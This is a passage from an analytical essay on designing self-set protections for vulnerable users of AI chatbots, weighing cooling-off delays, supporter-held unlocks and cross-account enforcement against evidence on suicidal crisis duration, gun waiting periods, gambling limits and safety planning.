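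A weaker alert could leave Ruth worse off than no alert, even if it worked as designed each time it was sent. If it reached her sister in only 20 crises and her sister relaxed in the same way, the sister would learn of 28, two fewer than when she relied on the phone.

It isn't clear how often supporters relax like this. The studies of gamblers and bridges did not measure it, and a provider could not tell from its own logs, because they don't record phone calls between supporters and the person in crisis. Researchers could ask supporters how often they were in touch with the person before the alert was set up and how often they were in touch a few months later.

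The risk is also fairly easy to reduce. When Ruth's sister accepts the invitation, the company could tell her that a month without alerts may mean that Ruth is well, has kept her distress to herself, or has been using another account. It could then ask her to keep ringing Ruth as often as before.

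## Does a delay before a protection switches off help?

A cooling-off delay probably helps most when the urge passes within a few hours. It helps least in a manic episode or a long depression, which can outlast any wait that people would put up with. No trial seems to have tested a delay on a self-set AI protection, so the case for a delay rests on an economic model, studies of how long suicidal thoughts last, and existing waits for guns, gambling and phone apps.

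Under the usual proposal, a change that tightens a protection takes effect at once, while a change that loosens it takes effect after a fixed wait, during which the person can cancel the request. If Ruth adds a second subject to her restriction at two in the morning, the assistant immediately starts declining to discuss it. If she asks to lift the restriction, it might stay in place for another day, and if she feels different by lunchtime, she can cancel the request without the restriction ever having been off.

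The provider has to decide what counts as loosening. Shortening the wait must count, or Ruth could cut it from a day to nothing and then switch everything off. Replacing her sister with another supporter should count until the new person accepts, or nobody would receive the alert in the meantime. Tightening at once is less risky, but a person shaken by a bad night may choose a wait that is too long. The provider could apply the new restriction immediately but ask for confirmation the next afternoon before making the wait longer than a day.

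### Why asking in advance changes the answer

In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, the economist David Laibson studied a financial version of this rule. He described a consumer who can hold savings in an asset but has to start selling it one period before the money arrives, so they can still get at the savings, but not on impulse.

Laibson's consumer discounts the future in a particular way, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting. They count what happens now in full and multiply everything later by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. If *u*₀ is how good things are now and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are how good they will be in later periods, the consumer values the whole as:

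*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

Here δ is ordinary steady discounting, which hardly matters over a day or two, so we can set it to 1.

Suppose that lifting the restriction would bring Ruth relief worth 6 when it comes off and cost her 10 the day after, and that β is 0.5. She then values her two options like this:

- Lifting it now: 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1
- Asking for a lift after the wait: 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2

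She would switch the restriction off if it lifted at once, but she wouldn't ask to have it lifted after a delay. The relief and the harm are the same size in both cases. The delay works because it moves the relief into the future, where she discounts it as heavily as the harm.

If *r* is the relief and *c* the cost, Ruth lifts the restriction immediately when *r* is more than β*c*, but asks for a delayed lift only when *r* is more than *c*. With a cost of 10, the delay changes her decision when the relief is between 5 and 10. Below 5, she would have left the restriction in place anyway. Above 10, she asks and waits, and she would also choose to lift it in a calm week. So a delay still lets her lift the restriction if she has really changed her mind, which a permanent lock would not.

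A short wait can work, as long as it stops the relief from feeling immediate. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) makes the same point about phone apps. If temptation fades quickly, a pause of a few minutes may be enough, because the person is then deciding for a few minutes ahead rather than for right now.

### When a crisis changes what a person values

In the model, Ruth still sees the cost as 10 on her bad night and is only impatient. But in despair she may feel that tomorrow hardly matters, so the cost looks more like 4. A delayed lift is then worth 0.5 × (6 − 4), or +1, and she asks for it. In a manic episode she may see no cost at all, so the delayed lift is worth +3.

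In these cases the delay doesn't discourage the request. It can help only if the crisis ends during the wait and Ruth then drops the request. A ten-minute pause could be enough for impatience, but the length of a wait meant to outlast a crisis must be based on how long crises last.

It also matters whether people in distress can foresee that they will feel better. Coppersmith, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Do people know how suicidal they will be?*, asked 94 adults with recent suicidal thoughts to predict each evening how severe those thoughts would be the next day. They overestimated their desire to die on 37% of days and underestimated it on 27%. Most errors were small, and an exact match was the most common result. Their predictions depended partly on how they felt on the day they made them.

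This gives modest support to waiting, since tomorrow tends to turn out slightly better than people expect. However, participants made their predictions about an hour before their usual bedtime, whatever kind of day it had been. Someone at the worst point of a crisis may predict tomorrow much less accurately.

### How long suicidal crises last

The best-known figure comes from a 2009 study in which the Austrian psychiatrist Eberhard Deisenhammer and his colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. The figure leaves out everyone whose crisis went on for days without an attempt, and everyone who died, so it is limited evidence that suicidal crises are brief, although people often cite it for that.

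Self-injury without suicidal intent can follow a thought just as fast. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* reports that people typically act between one and 30 minutes after the thought. If a conversation the protection blocks would add to the danger in those minutes, even an hour's delay would help.

All of these interview figures depend on what people remember of a crisis. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* found that adolescents were more likely to under-report suicidal thoughts afterwards if the thoughts had been infrequent or mild, and suggests that fleeting thoughts may also be harder to recall. A person who has forgotten several brief episodes may describe only the long one, which would make crises look longer than they are. But a patient might also date the crisis from the final decision and leave out the days before it, which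 would make it look shorter. And Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues (2015), in *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time*, could establish when suicidal thoughts began for only 2,274 of 2,818 emergency patients in Japan.

Asking people at the time avoids much of this. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults for up to 42 days and collected 20,255 short phone surveys, some hours apart and others every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average, with wide differences between people. The estimates depended heavily on how often people were surveyed. The researchers' model estimated that a severe spell of wanting to die lasted 9.5 hours when it used the surveys taken hours apart, but 1.4 hours when it used the ten-minute surveys.

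These durations are for a single surge in suicidal thinking, not the whole crisis that Ruth's protections are for. A person may have several surges in one bad week. Coppersmith and colleagues found that a person's intent to act predicted their later intent for only two to three hours, whereas their desire to die predicted later desire for about 20 hours. For participants who rarely had surges, the researchers also left out any that were still going at bedtime and had passed by the next day, although those would matter most to somebody awake at two in the morning.

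People whose crisis outlasts a short delay may also be in more danger. *Association between the onset timing of suicidal ideation and the means* studied patients with schizophrenia who had attempted suicide. Those whose suicidal thoughts had begun before the day of the attempt used more dangerous means than those whose thoughts began that day. Mania lasts even longer, since psychiatrists generally diagnose a manic episode only after at least a week of symptoms, unless the person needs hospital care sooner.

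### Choosing a length

Suppose that 90% of crises are short, with a median of four hours, and 10% are long, with a median of ten days. Suppose too that durations are exponential, meaning that a crisis is as likely to end in the next hour however long it has already lasted. The share of crises still going *t* hours after a request is then:

0.9 × 2^(−*t*/4) + 0.1 × 2^(−*t*/240)

| Wait | Short crises still going | Long crises still going | All crises still going |
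|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | Nearly 100% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 99% | 55% |
| 12 hours | 13% | 97% | 21% |
| 24 hours | 2% | 93% | 11% |
| 3 days | Almost none | 81% | 8% |
| 7 days | Almost none | 62% | 6% |
| 30 days | Almost none | 13% | 1% |

With these invented numbers, a one-day wait outlasts nearly all the short crises. Extending it to three days lowers the total only from 11% to 8%, and makes everyone with a good reason to change their settings wait two more days. A single wait for all users should therefore probably be about a day. People who know that their crises are long could choose a longer one. Ruth might keep a one-day wait on her topic restriction and set a one-month wait on the alert she made for mania.

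The 11% figure is based on one request per crisis, which may be too optimistic. Long crises are rare in this example but account for about 87% of the hours people spend in crisis. If people were equally likely to ask at any hour of a crisis, most requests would come from the long ones, and about 81% of all requests would outlast a 24-hour wait. Most people probably ask early, so the true figure would fall between 11% and 81%. A provider that sees many requests outlast the wait can't conclude that the people making them were well and had simply changed their minds.

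The time of day when the wait ends also matters. If Ruth asks at two in the morning, a 24-hour wait ends at two the next morning, when she may be alone and awake again. According to the review of self-injury research mentioned above, intense and persistent thoughts of self-injury become more likely as the day goes on. Ending the wait at noon would be better, even though it would then last 34 hours.

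### Phone limits with a built-in pause

The closest experiment to a test of self-set AI protections is about social media. In *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen 60% of them could also use it to cap their daily time on other apps, and the phone closed an app once they reached its cap.

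The researchers randomly split this group into five. One subgroup could extend a cap immediately, three had to wait two, five or 20 minutes respectively, and one could not extend it at all. Changes to the caps themselves took effect the next day, even if they made the caps stricter, so the setup did not quite match the asymmetric rule.

Over 12 weeks, access to the caps reduced time on six tempting kinds of app, including Facebook, YouTube and web browsers, by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Using a cap was optional, but 78% of the group still had one strict enough to matter in the final weeks, and only about 4% opted out permanently. The caps people chose would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, and Allcott and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to people extending the caps. People also spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, about half of the time the caps had saved.

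The published results combine all five versions, so they don't show whether a 20-minute wait worked better than no wait. In their 2026 brief, the researchers said that comparison was forthcoming. They also said that people may regret a limit and abandon the tool if they can't relax it at all, but that a limit does little if it is too easy to relax. The comparison should help settle this trade-off. Most limits built into phones are easy to relax, since users can override Apple's and Google's immediately.

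Even the full results won't help much in understanding crises, because the participants were people who wanted to scroll less. Even if a two-minute pause is long enough for someone who is bored, it may be far too short for someone in despair.

### Waiting periods for guns

The stakes in firearm laws are closer to those of Ruth's bad night. Many American states have at some point made people wait, typically for two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes elsewhere from 1970 to 2014. Gun homicides fell by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%, or 22 to 35 fewer gun suicides a year in an average state.

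They also used a natural experiment. A federal law created new waiting periods in 19 states between 1994 and 1998, so those states had not chosen the timing. Gun homicides again fell by 17%, and gun suicides by 6%.

The evidence for suicide is weaker than for homicide, because only the suicide result disappeared when Luca and colleagues allowed each state to have its own long-term trend. Some of their analyses also suggested that suicides by other methods rose, which would offset part of the gain. These laws apply to every buyer, so they are more like a safeguard set by a provider than one people set for themselves. The findings support the idea that a few days' delay can save lives, including among people who never asked for it, but a shop can withhold a gun far more completely than one chatbot can withhold a conversation.

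### Lists that people join themselves

A person who fears a future crisis can ask the state to add them to a voluntary do-not-sell list, which stops licensed dealers from selling them a gun. They can later ask to come off it. Washington State passed the first law creating such a list in 2018, and Virginia's list opened in 2021.

Washington lets a person withdraw once seven days have passed since they signed up, while in Virginia the police remove a name 21 days after the person asks. Washington's rule protects someone who signs up during a crisis, but after the first week they could ask to leave during any later crisis. Virginia's wait starts with each request, however long ago the person signed up. Ruth sets up her protections in a calm week and needs them months later, so she needs a wait like Virginia's.

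Gambling regulators have adopted the asymmetric rule almost exactly. In Sweden, a gambler can lower their deposit limit immediately, but an increase takes at least 72 hours to take effect. Britain's Gambling Commission requires online operators to wait 24 hours before increasing a limit, and the customer must then confirm that they still want the increase.

The confirmation is worth copying because it would leave Ruth's restriction in place if she forgot about her request. Without it, she could ask at two in the morning, feel better by breakfast, forget to cancel, and find the restriction gone in her next crisis. These rules are not evidence that 24 or 72 hours is the right length, though, and a gambler raising a limit may be under much less strain than someone in a suicidal crisis.

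### A waiting period for a chatbot's answers

Cansu Canca, an ethicist at Northeastern University in Boston, and a colleague tested how chatbots respond to requests for dangerous information about self-harm. In 2025, she said a waiting period like the one some US states have for guns could be appropriate for such requests, according to The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent*. She also recognised that some people have harmless reasons for asking.

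Her proposal would delay an answer for everyone, whereas the asymmetric rule delays a change only for people who chose to make that change difficult. A nurse or a novelist would probably put up with a wait, which would hinder them less than a permanent refusal. But after a day's wait, the chatbot would also give the information to somebody whose crisis lasts ten days. A permanent refusal seems safer for the most dangerous details. A self-set delay suits conversations that are harmless for most people but bad for a particular person, such as those about the subject Ruth barred.

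### Time spent alone, or somewhere else

A delay could do harm if the assistant only says that the change will take effect tomorrow. Ruth would have shown that something is wrong and been left alone with it. People held back at a bridge had someone beside them, and a countdown on a screen is a poor replacement for that. The assistant could keep the restriction in place while asking Ruth what has happened tonight, showing her the note she wrote to herself in spring, and offering to help her write to her sister.

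She may also spend the wait on another app. In the example with 6 and 10, lifting the restriction at once was worth +1 to her, so getting the same relief elsewhere tonight is worth 1 minus the effort of switching. If another chatbot is already on her phone, that effort is close to zero and the delay achieves very little. If she wants one particular companion and a substitute would bring relief of only 4, switching is worth 4 − 5, or −1, and she doesn't do it. The delay should therefore work better on her companion app than on her topic restriction.

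Laibson suggested that new financial products may have reduced American saving by making it easier to get at money quickly, which removed a way for people to commit themselves to saving. A free second account could similarly weaken Ruth's restriction by giving her an easy way around it.

A longer wait can lead more people to switch to another app. Someone who would wait 20 minutes may not wait a day, and the app they switch to may be less careful than the one they left. The phone-limit experiment may eventually show whether people switch more when the delay is longer. Until then, designers should not assume that a week protects people better than a day just because it outlasts more crises.

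### Requests filed in advance

If someone can switch the protection off at any time after the wait ends, they can prepare for a bad night without quite admitting it. On a calm Tuesday, Ruth might ask to switch it off, just in case, and then not confirm the request. Three weeks later, at two in the morning, she could confirm it in seconds with no further wait.

People can fall into this without meaning to, because a request seems harmless if they don't expect to use it. The control group in the phone-limit experiment underestimated how much they would use the apps, though only by about 4%.

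The simplest remedy is to limit the time for confirming a request. Ruth could have from noon until eight in the evening on the day the wait ends, after which an unconfirmed request would lapse. The provider should also allow only one open request at a time and start a new wait with each new request. She could still file a request every day so that one wait is always about to end, but she would have to do it deliberately, and most people would find it tedious.

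A person who is well could still ask on Tuesday and confirm on Wednesday afternoon, so the expiry would not get in the way of an ordinary revision.

### What has to stay open during the wait

A delay is most harmful when the protection itself is faulty, for instance if Ruth's restriction also blocks her requests for comfort. If she could lift it at once, she would lose a minute, but with a one-day wait, her own safeguard would keep her from getting help all night.

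So crisis support must stay available whatever she has restricted and however long the wait. She should be able to tell the assistant that she is thinking about suicide and get a proper response. It should still give her crisis lines and emergency numbers, go through a safety plan with her and help her reach her sister. The provider should build in these exceptions from the start and not let users remove them, because someone setting restrictions in a calm week may not foresee what they will need in a crisis.

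Exceptions of this kind are safer than an emergency button that lifts the restriction. Once people learned that claiming an emergency ended the wait, they could easily get round it, and the provider would have to decide who was telling the truth. If help is always available, Ruth does not have to prove anything to get it, and the subject she barred can stay barred. The assistant would still misjudge some messages, so she also needs a quick way to report a mistaken refusal. The assistant could then go straight back to talking about how she is feeling, and leave any change to the restriction's wording for the daytime.

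She should also be able to cancel her request, add a protection, see how much time is left and close her account. Closing the account would end the restriction, but a company can't reasonably make someone stay a customer for their own good. An alert to her sister raises another problem because it shares sensitive information about Ruth. European data-protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. A company that relies on Ruth's consent to send the alert might therefore not be allowed to make her wait a day to cancel it, even if she asked for the wait herself.

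## Should someone else hold the unlock?

A supporter should usually be able to slow down a change to someone's protections, but not to block it for good. With a supporter-held unlock, the user can loosen a protection only if the supporter agrees. The main weakness of a fixed delay is that a crisis can outlast it, and a supporter such as Ruth's sister may notice when that happens. But this arrangement also gives the supporter power over someone who is unwell, and some supporters would misuse it.

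### Four degrees of power

Ruth could give her sister any of four powers, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Her sister hears about a crisis. She gets a message if Ruth's conversations suggest danger, and decides what to do.
- Her sister hears about a disabling attempt, even if nothing Ruth typed looked alarming.
- Her sister can delay the change, for example from one day to four, but cannot stop it.
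- Her sister can refuse the change, and the protection stays on until she agrees.

Trusted Contact gives a supporter the first power but only a small part of the second, because the only change it tells them about is their own removal. ChatGPT does not appear to let an adult's supporter delay or refuse anything. Ruth's sister can refuse, though, if she is the only one who knows the passcode to a phone blocker.

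Gun law has gone further with notices. The Washington State Legislature's *Voluntary waiver of firearm rights*, the law behind the state's do-not-sell list, lets people who sign up name a relative, a professional or someone else as a contact. The state notifies the contact if the person who signed up tries to buy a gun or asks to end the waiver. The contact can't object, and the state must restore the person's eligibility within seven days of a request to end the waiver, so the contact may have several days to call the person or almost none. The person can also change the contact's details before making the request, and the law doesn't require notice to the old address. An AI provider should send a notice to the old address whenever the details change.

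Under another Washington rule, when police have to notify a family or household member before returning a gun, they must then keep it for 72 hours, according to Giffords' *Firearm relinquishment in Washington*. The person notified can't refuse the return, but has three days to act.

Families also make their own arrangements. A brother might keep a person's spare medicine or store their gun, and a friend might set the passcode on their phone. The brother can hand back a few days' medicine at a time, and software could similarly lift a restriction for one afternoon. It is uncertain how often holders give in, or how often the owner finds another supply. If Ruth can reset a passcode through her own account, her sister doesn't really hold the unlock. Accountability software sends a chosen person reports of what someone does online, but usually gives that person no say in it. It would reveal far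 more about Ruth than an alert does.

### Choosing a supporter

In *Pick Someone Who Can Kick Your Ass*, Barros Pena, Kursar and colleagues (2021) followed 14 people with mental health conditions for 90 days as they used Toucan, an app for bank customers. Each user chose an "ally", whom the app texted when the user's balance was low or their spending or cash withdrawals were high. The text gave no figures and only suggested getting in touch. Users and allies talked about money more often and with less stigma. However, the study had no control group, and one of the researchers had founded the company behind the app.

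Two users and an ally noticed that it was easy to stop the alerts by changing the thresholds. One woman raised hers, but only because the texts were worrying her partner. A daughter believed that her mother had sometimes lied to her about what had caused an alert.

Two users then proposed something close to a supporter-held unlock. A 60-year-old man with bipolar disorder, whose ally was his sister, suggested that changing the alerts might need her approval. The other wanted the user and ally to agree on the settings together and each enter a password to change them, but she did not want the app to stop anyone from spending money. The trial did not test either idea. Ruth could make the same distinction between alerts and restrictions by asking her sister to approve any change to the alert, while keeping control of the topic restriction herself.

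The man's sister thought he had chosen her over his wife because his illness affected his wife more directly. Choosing someone less directly affected is sensible, since conflict with other people was the most common trigger for the crises that Ajmani and colleagues studied. Some people avoided relatives who already had enough to cope with.

People are right to be wary of giving someone else too much power. In Money and Mental Health's *A little help from my friends* (2019), 30% of participants felt the existing ways of letting someone help with their bank account were unsuitable for them. Their concerns included abuse and handing over too much power. The charity recommended letting people choose how much power to give and for how long. Lees, who works there, reports that a later study found some improvement but many of the same problems.

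Some people may be pressured into naming a supporter. A university might want a student to name one before returning from sick leave, or an employer might ask the same of Ruth. Washington's gun law forbids anyone to require a waiver as a condition of a job, benefits or services, and AI protections need the same rule. It would not make the safeguards easier to get around, because it only protects people from being forced to sign up. Pressure from a partner is harder to prevent, but the provider can at least let only the user start the arrangement and give the supporter the weakest power by default.

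### A request at two in the morning

Suppose Ruth has given her sister the power to refuse changes to her topic restriction. At two in the morning, Ruth asks the assistant to lift the restriction. The assistant shows her the message it will send her sister and gives her ten minutes to withdraw the request. If she withdraws it, her sister isn't woken, and the restriction has stayed on the whole time.

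Otherwise, her sister gets a message that Ruth has asked to loosen a protection, with a request to speak to Ruth before answering. The message should not include the barred subject or anything Ruth has typed. But too little detail is also a problem. One Toucan ally said he could get five texts without knowing whether they were about ordinary bills or something to worry about. Another suggested green, amber and red warnings. If Ruth agreed in advance, the message could at least include which protection she wants to loosen and when she asked.

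Her sister then rings. Ruth can make this call easier by using a calm week to write questions for her sister to ask, such as how much Ruth has slept and whether she would have wanted the same thing last Tuesday. Safety plans, which people at risk of suicide write with a clinician, include a similar list of personal warning signs. In *Veteran experiences with suicide ideation, suicide attempt, and social support* (2023), veterans remembered this part best, although about half could not recall making a plan at all. Ruth could still lie, but that is harder to get away with on the phone to her sister than on a settings page.

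Her sister's answer should affect when the restriction comes off:

- If she agrees, Ruth can lift it from noon the next day.
- If she doesn't answer, Ruth can lift it from noon three days later.
- If she refuses, it stays on for a week, and Ruth can then ask again.

Even if Ruth's sister agrees, the unlock doesn't take effect that night. If it did, Ruth would have a reason to wake her and plead, and her exhausted sister would have a reason to give in. The wait also lets her sister change her mind in the morning.

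If her sister's silence counted as agreement, Ruth could get around the safeguard by asking while her sister was asleep. If it counted as refusal, Ruth could be stuck for months because her sister was in hospital or no longer speaking to her. A longer wait avoids both problems, although a manic episode could easily last more than three days.

Refusals also need a limit, because Ruth's sister might simply disapprove of the subject and keep refusing after Ruth is well. A second refusal in a row should need someone else's support. Whether her sister may overrule Ruth at all is a moral question, which also arises for people who make decisions under a psychiatric directive.

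Making these decisions could be hard on Ruth's sister. *Family connections vs treatment at usual optimized in the treatment of relatives*, the plan for a trial of a 12-session support programme, describes guilt, fear, hopelessness, depression and anxiety among relatives of people with suicidal behaviour. If Ruth came to harm after her sister agreed to a change or slept through the message, her sister might blame herself for years. The provider should tell her from the start that she isn't expected to be available at all hours, and that she can give up the power to refuse changes and still receive alerts.

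### One supporter or three

Ruth could also share the job among three people. Suppose that each of them answers within an hour with a probability of 0.6, and that whether one answers has no bearing on the others. The chances of getting enough answers are then:

- One supporter: 0.6, or 60%
- Any one of three: 1 − 0.4³, or 94%
- Two of three: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 65%

Needing only one answer out of three gives by far the best chance of a quick answer, but that answer may be wrong. Suppose a supporter who answers during a crisis has a 20% chance of giving in, and one who answers when Ruth is well and has a good reason has a 90% chance of agreeing. Within the hour, each supporter then has a 12% chance of wrongly agreeing in a crisis (0.6 × 0.2) and a 54% chance of rightly agreeing when she is well (0.6 × 0.9).

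| Rule | Enough people answer | They wrongly agree in a crisis | They rightly agree when she is well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporter | 60% | 12% | 54% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 32% | 90% |
| Two of three | 65% | 4% | 56% |

If any one of three can approve the change, Ruth can go from one to the next until somebody says yes. If two must approve it, she is much less likely to persuade them during a crisis, but a sensible request is also more likely to have to wait. The provider can get most of both advantages by requiring one person for the phone call and two for the approval. It could message all three and ask any one of them to ring Ruth, which gives her a 94% chance of hearing from someone within the hour if everyone who answers also rings. Two would still have to agree to lift the restriction early, but they wouldn't need to do so within the hour, because nothing changes before noon.

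These figures are probably too optimistic for two in the morning. If each person has only a 20% chance of answering at that hour, the three rules give 20%, 49% and 10%. The supporters may also all be unavailable at once for the same reason, such as a family wedding. In the extreme case where either all answer or none do, three supporters are no more available than one. A friend in another time zone might help more than two extra relatives nearby.

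Three people can also each assume that one of the others has rung. The app could show when somebody has taken on the call. A larger group means that more people know about Ruth's illness, and there is a greater chance of including someone who misuses the role.

If the crisis began with a quarrel with her sister, Ruth should be able to exclude her sister from the unlock decision for the night. Ruth could also use this option to exclude whoever is strictest. But if the other two must then both agree to the unlock, the chance that they wrongly do so within the hour falls to 1.4%, provided they are no easier to persuade than her sister. There is still an 84% chance that at least one of them answers.

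### What safety planning can tell us

The best-known study of safety planning, *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018), covered veterans who had gone to an emergency department because of concerns about suicide. One group made a safety plan, which covers ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the home safer, and then received follow-up calls. The other group received usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of the 1,186 people in the safety planning group showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of the 454 in the usual care group (Healio, 2018). The safety planning group was also twice as likely to attend mental health appointments (Suicide Prevention Resource Center, *Safety Planning Intervention versus Usual Care*).

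The researchers compared patients at five emergency departments with patients at four others, which NEJM Journal Watch says they identified retrospectively. They did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Social workers or psychologists also called each patient in the first group an average of 3.7 times. The result is for the plans and calls together, so it cannot show how much the friends or relatives named in a plan contributed.

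A later trial randomised people but also did not test the supporter's part separately. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) followed 655 people for a year after they left jail. Those who made a plan and had calls from a clinician averaged 1.82 suicide events a year (including attempts, preparations and hospital stays), compared with 3.11 for the others. After adjustment, the rate was 42% lower with the plan. The improvement was mainly among people with many events, since about the same share of each group had none (45% and 47%). A stronger sense of belonging explained only 5.3% of the effect, below the researchers' 10% threshold for a meaningful share. But people can feel that they belong without having a supporter to ring, so this is only indirect evidence about supporters.

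Involving families may help people get further care. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes a randomised trial of a crisis programme for young people and their families. In the programme group, 92% received follow-up care, compared with 76% under usual care. The programme combined family involvement with safety planning, so the trial could not separate their effects.

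One study, *Predictive importance of social contacts on US veteran suicide*, looked at named contacts separately, using the records of 1,602 veterans in San Diego. People whose plan named nobody to call for help had about twice the odds of a suicide attempt or death in the next year (an odds ratio of 2.11). This doesn't show that adding a name would have protected them, since people with nobody to name may be more isolated or more unwell. Thirty percent of the plans lacked a contact for help or for distraction, so some of the people who most need a supporter to hold the unlock may have no one to ask.

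In all these studies, the contact was someone to turn to who had no power to refuse a request. The studies give some support to putting Ruth in touch with her sister, but they can't show that her sister should control the settings.

The older practice of no-suicide contracts gives a reason for caution about letting someone else hold the unlock. In these contracts, a patient promises a clinician not to act on suicidal thoughts and to seek help in a crisis. *Safety Planning*, a review of planning before patients leave hospital, reports no evidence that they work. Patients may feel coerced, or hide their thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. Ruth might feel the same about asking her sister to lift the restriction. If she opened another app to avoid asking, her sister wouldn't know, but if Ruth could turn the restriction off herself and her sister were notified, her sister might at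 least call.

### Leaving without putting the user in danger

If Ruth had named a controlling boyfriend instead of her sister, each alert would tell him when she was most vulnerable. If he could refuse changes, he might keep her from discussing a subject that had become important to her, such as how to leave him. Removing him could be dangerous if the system notified him, as Trusted Contact does.

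Ruth needs a way to remove her boyfriend that immediately ends his access and his power without notifying him. But on a bad night, she could also use it to remove a sister who was trying to help. The provider can limit this by keeping the topic restriction in place after a supporter is removed, with the usual delay on any change. She could still remove her boyfriend immediately, but removing a supporter would do little to help her get around her own rule.

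This doesn't work for an alert, because removing the only person who receives it also removes the protection. A second supporter, chosen in advance, could take over. If there isn't one, the private exit should probably still work immediately, even though some people will use it in a crisis. Otherwise, the alert would keep sending information about a frightened person to someone who may hurt them.

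A private exit could also leave Ruth's sister trusting an alert that no longer reaches her. The app can't show her whether the arrangement is still active, because a controlling partner in her role could check the same screen. When supporters accept the invitation, the app should therefore also warn them that the arrangement may end without notice.

Periodic renewal would limit how long such a misunderstanding could last. The provider could ask Ruth and her sister separately, perhaps every six months, whether they want to continue, and end the arrangement if either does not reply. This would also help after a divorce or a falling-out, and would let a tired supporter stop without refusing outright. A controlling partner could still stand over Ruth while she renewed, so she would need the private exit as well.

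Ruth might also let the arrangement lapse because the renewal date fell during a depression. Giving her a month to reply would make this less likely, since only 13% of even the long crises last 30 days under the invented durations used earlier for delays. If the arrangement does lapse, her topic restriction should stay on, with the ordinary delay on any change.

A professional could take the place of a relative. One Toucan user preferred her support workers to her family because she found the workers easier to talk to about money. They were willing, but their employer barred them from contacting her by mobile phone, so she never had an ally in the app. *Pre-implementation adaptation of suicide safety planning intervention using peer support* also describes a safety plan in which veterans can list a professional, a hotline or a peer to call in a crisis.

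A professional may be harder to wear down than a sister and is less likely to be part of a family quarrel. Few professionals would answer at two in the morning, but the restriction could stay on until they decided the next day, and a crisis line could talk to Ruth in the meantime. But a therapist who sees her once a fortnight may be easier to mislead, particularly if she is cheerful and persuasive in the early days of mania. Ruth may also tell a therapist less if she fears being admitted to hospital. If both are willing, she could require her sister and her therapist to agree, since her sister knows how she normally behaves and her therapist has less reason to give in.

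## Can a protection follow a person across accounts, devices and apps without identifying them?

A protection can follow Ruth between apps on her phone without anyone learning her name. Following her to a new account on a different device requires either checking everyone who signs up or having some lasting way to recognise her. Cryptography can keep her name out of such a check, but everyone else who signs up still has to go through it.

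### Why a new account is hard to catch

Suppose Ruth opens a second account to discuss a subject she barred on her first. She won't mention the restriction, and her sign-up form will look the same as that of someone who never set one. The company can therefore detect her only if it requires everyone who signs up to show that they are not under a protection, or if it can link the new account to the old one through something Ruth can't get rid of, such as her phone, bank card or legal identity.

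The argument is mostly right, but Ruth only has to be unable to get rid of the mark tonight. If the mark is on her phone, she could buy a new one next week, but by then she may feel different. For short crises, a mark that takes a few days to remove may work nearly as well as a permanent one, and it is much less intrusive.

A company could also try to recognise Ruth by how she writes and what she writes about. That amounts to tracking, since the company would have to profile everybody's conversations. A wrong match would also apply the rule she set for herself to a stranger.

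The company could also do without a list or an identity check and treat every new account cautiously for its first day, whoever opened it. A new account would then be no use to Ruth on her bad night. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) calculates how much is lost through this kind of caution when people can shed a bad reputation by changing their name. In its model, strangers meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate, and newcomers must put up with poor treatment at first. If a share α of the players leaves and is replaced in each round, the average loss compared with full cooperation is about α/(2 − α), or 5% when α is a tenth. The paper proves that no stable arrangement can do much better while players can change names freely.

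The model is about people who harm others, but one of its examples is relevant here. An online support group for parents of premature babies began checking its members after a girl had deceived them for months, and the suspicion put some newcomers off. If a chatbot is more cautious on an account's first day, it could also put off people who turn to it for the first time in distress. Ruth could avoid that first-day caution by opening a spare account in a calm week.

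Pendse and colleagues use a similar default in their digital advance directive. An app would ask for the directive before a person starts using it, and would collect no data about anyone who didn't provide one. Ruth would gain nothing by hiding her directive from such an app. But that default has little downside for the user, whereas a cautious default on sensitive subjects would affect everyone who wants to discuss them.

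### From one account to a whole network

The table lists five designs, from the narrowest reach to the widest.

| Design | What it can stop | Who learns what | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account setting | The barred use on one account | The company knows about the protection | A new account or another app |
| Device or operating-system setting | The barred use in any app on the device that obeys the setting | The apps receive the setting, but need no name | Another device |
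| Network filter | Chosen services, on every device that uses the connection | Whoever runs the filter can see which services people contact | Another connection |
| Shared register | New accounts at every service that takes part | The register's operator knows who joined, and may see which services people use | Services outside the scheme, or someone else's identity |
| Cryptographic proof | The same as a register | The service learns only whether the proof succeeded | The same as a register, plus a second credential |

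A company could let Ruth link her accounts in advance, so that a setting on one applies to all of them. She would choose to reveal that they belong to the same person, and the company wouldn't need to search for her other accounts. This would at least cover the accounts she already has, which are the quickest for her to reach.

Besides blocking apps, an operating system could send each AI app a short signal that the user has asked for cautious answers, and the app could apply it to any account on the phone. The signal should be one of a few standard settings, because if Ruth's phone sent every app a description of her own unusual subject, companies could recognise her by it. The operating system would also have to enforce the wait before she could loosen the setting; otherwise, she could switch off the signal for every app at once.

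A mark on a phone also affects anyone who borrows it. Separate profiles for each user would solve this, but then Ruth could create a new profile for herself to avoid the protection. The phone could copy her protection to any new profile for the first few days, which would be a small nuisance for her nephew if he borrowed it.

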